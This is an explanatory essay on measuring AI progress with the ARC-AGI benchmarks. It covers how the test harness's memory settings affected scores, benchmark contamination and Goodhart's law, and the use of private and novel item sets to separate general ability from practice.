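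In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the software that connected the model to the games. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

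In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two setups. The standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself, while the adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long records.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
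| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the adapted setup, but even maximum reasoning effort with the standard setup could not make up for the information the model lost between actions. The way the standard setup handled memory therefore explains most of its remaining failures. These results are what we would expect if memory were the limiting resource, but the limit came from the test software rather than the model's architecture.

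GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup in November. It scored 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Measuring progress between models requires keeping the setup the same. On the official standard test, OpenAI's scores rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, so most of the improvement came from the models. Comparing 7.8% with 100% would mix that improvement with the effect of the setup.

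The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fairest way to compare companies. ARC Prize now publishes standard and adapted results with separate labels. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking on the previous turn. The standard setup measures how well a model selects what to write down, which is narrower but still useful.

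### New ability or practice on the test

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on its items or similar ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) relates this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A rising score could then reflect memorised answers, practice with one kind of puzzle, or a more general ability.

New test questions can reveal that a model has memorised answers to old ones, provided the evaluator knows how hard the new questions are. Shojaee and colleagues compared the AIME mathematics exams of 2024 and 2025. People scored higher on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was easier, but the models scored lower. The models may have trained on the 2024 questions, which had been public for longer. Without the human scores, the models' lower scores could have meant that the 2025 exam was harder.

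ARC Prize keeps some of its items private for this reason, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says it reports record scores only on the semi-private and private sets. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize also confirmed that each task could be solved by at least two members of the public. Scores on public items can be a poor guide to scores on hidden ones. According to ARC Prize, one ARC-AGI-3 competitor found that results on public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score.

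Private items of the same kind still can't separate a general ability from practice with that kind of puzzle. For that, the evaluator needs a third set of items, which require the same ability in an unfamiliar form. Suppose an older and a newer model get these invented scores:

| Items | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| Private, of the same kind | 28% | 70% | 42 points |
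| Private, of a new kind | 25% | 35% | 10 points |

The newer model probably gained the extra 18 points on the published items because it had seen them or close copies. It is also better at this kind of puzzle, but only about 10 points of the gain carry over to the new kind. These subtractions are rough because a point may be harder to gain on one set than on another.

ARC Prize's November table shows both broad and narrow gains. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon all scored above 93% on ARC-AGI-2 and above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. These two models may have been trained on grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, but the gap doesn't prove that, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 also demand exploration and memory.

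Purpose-built systems have also improved quickly on private items. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The winning programs can run offline, and because the items are private, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the scores. However, their developers built them for this competition, so the scores show that a program can master this kind of puzzle but are weak evidence of how it would do on other tasks.

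Private items also become less useful once they are used, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company's servers. An evaluator who expects to test three generations of models could write all the items at the start, have people try them, and divide them at random into three sets of equal difficulty. Each generation would then get a set that no company had seen. The evaluator could also test each new model on the previous set, and a much higher score on that set than on the new one would suggest that the model had been trained on the old items.
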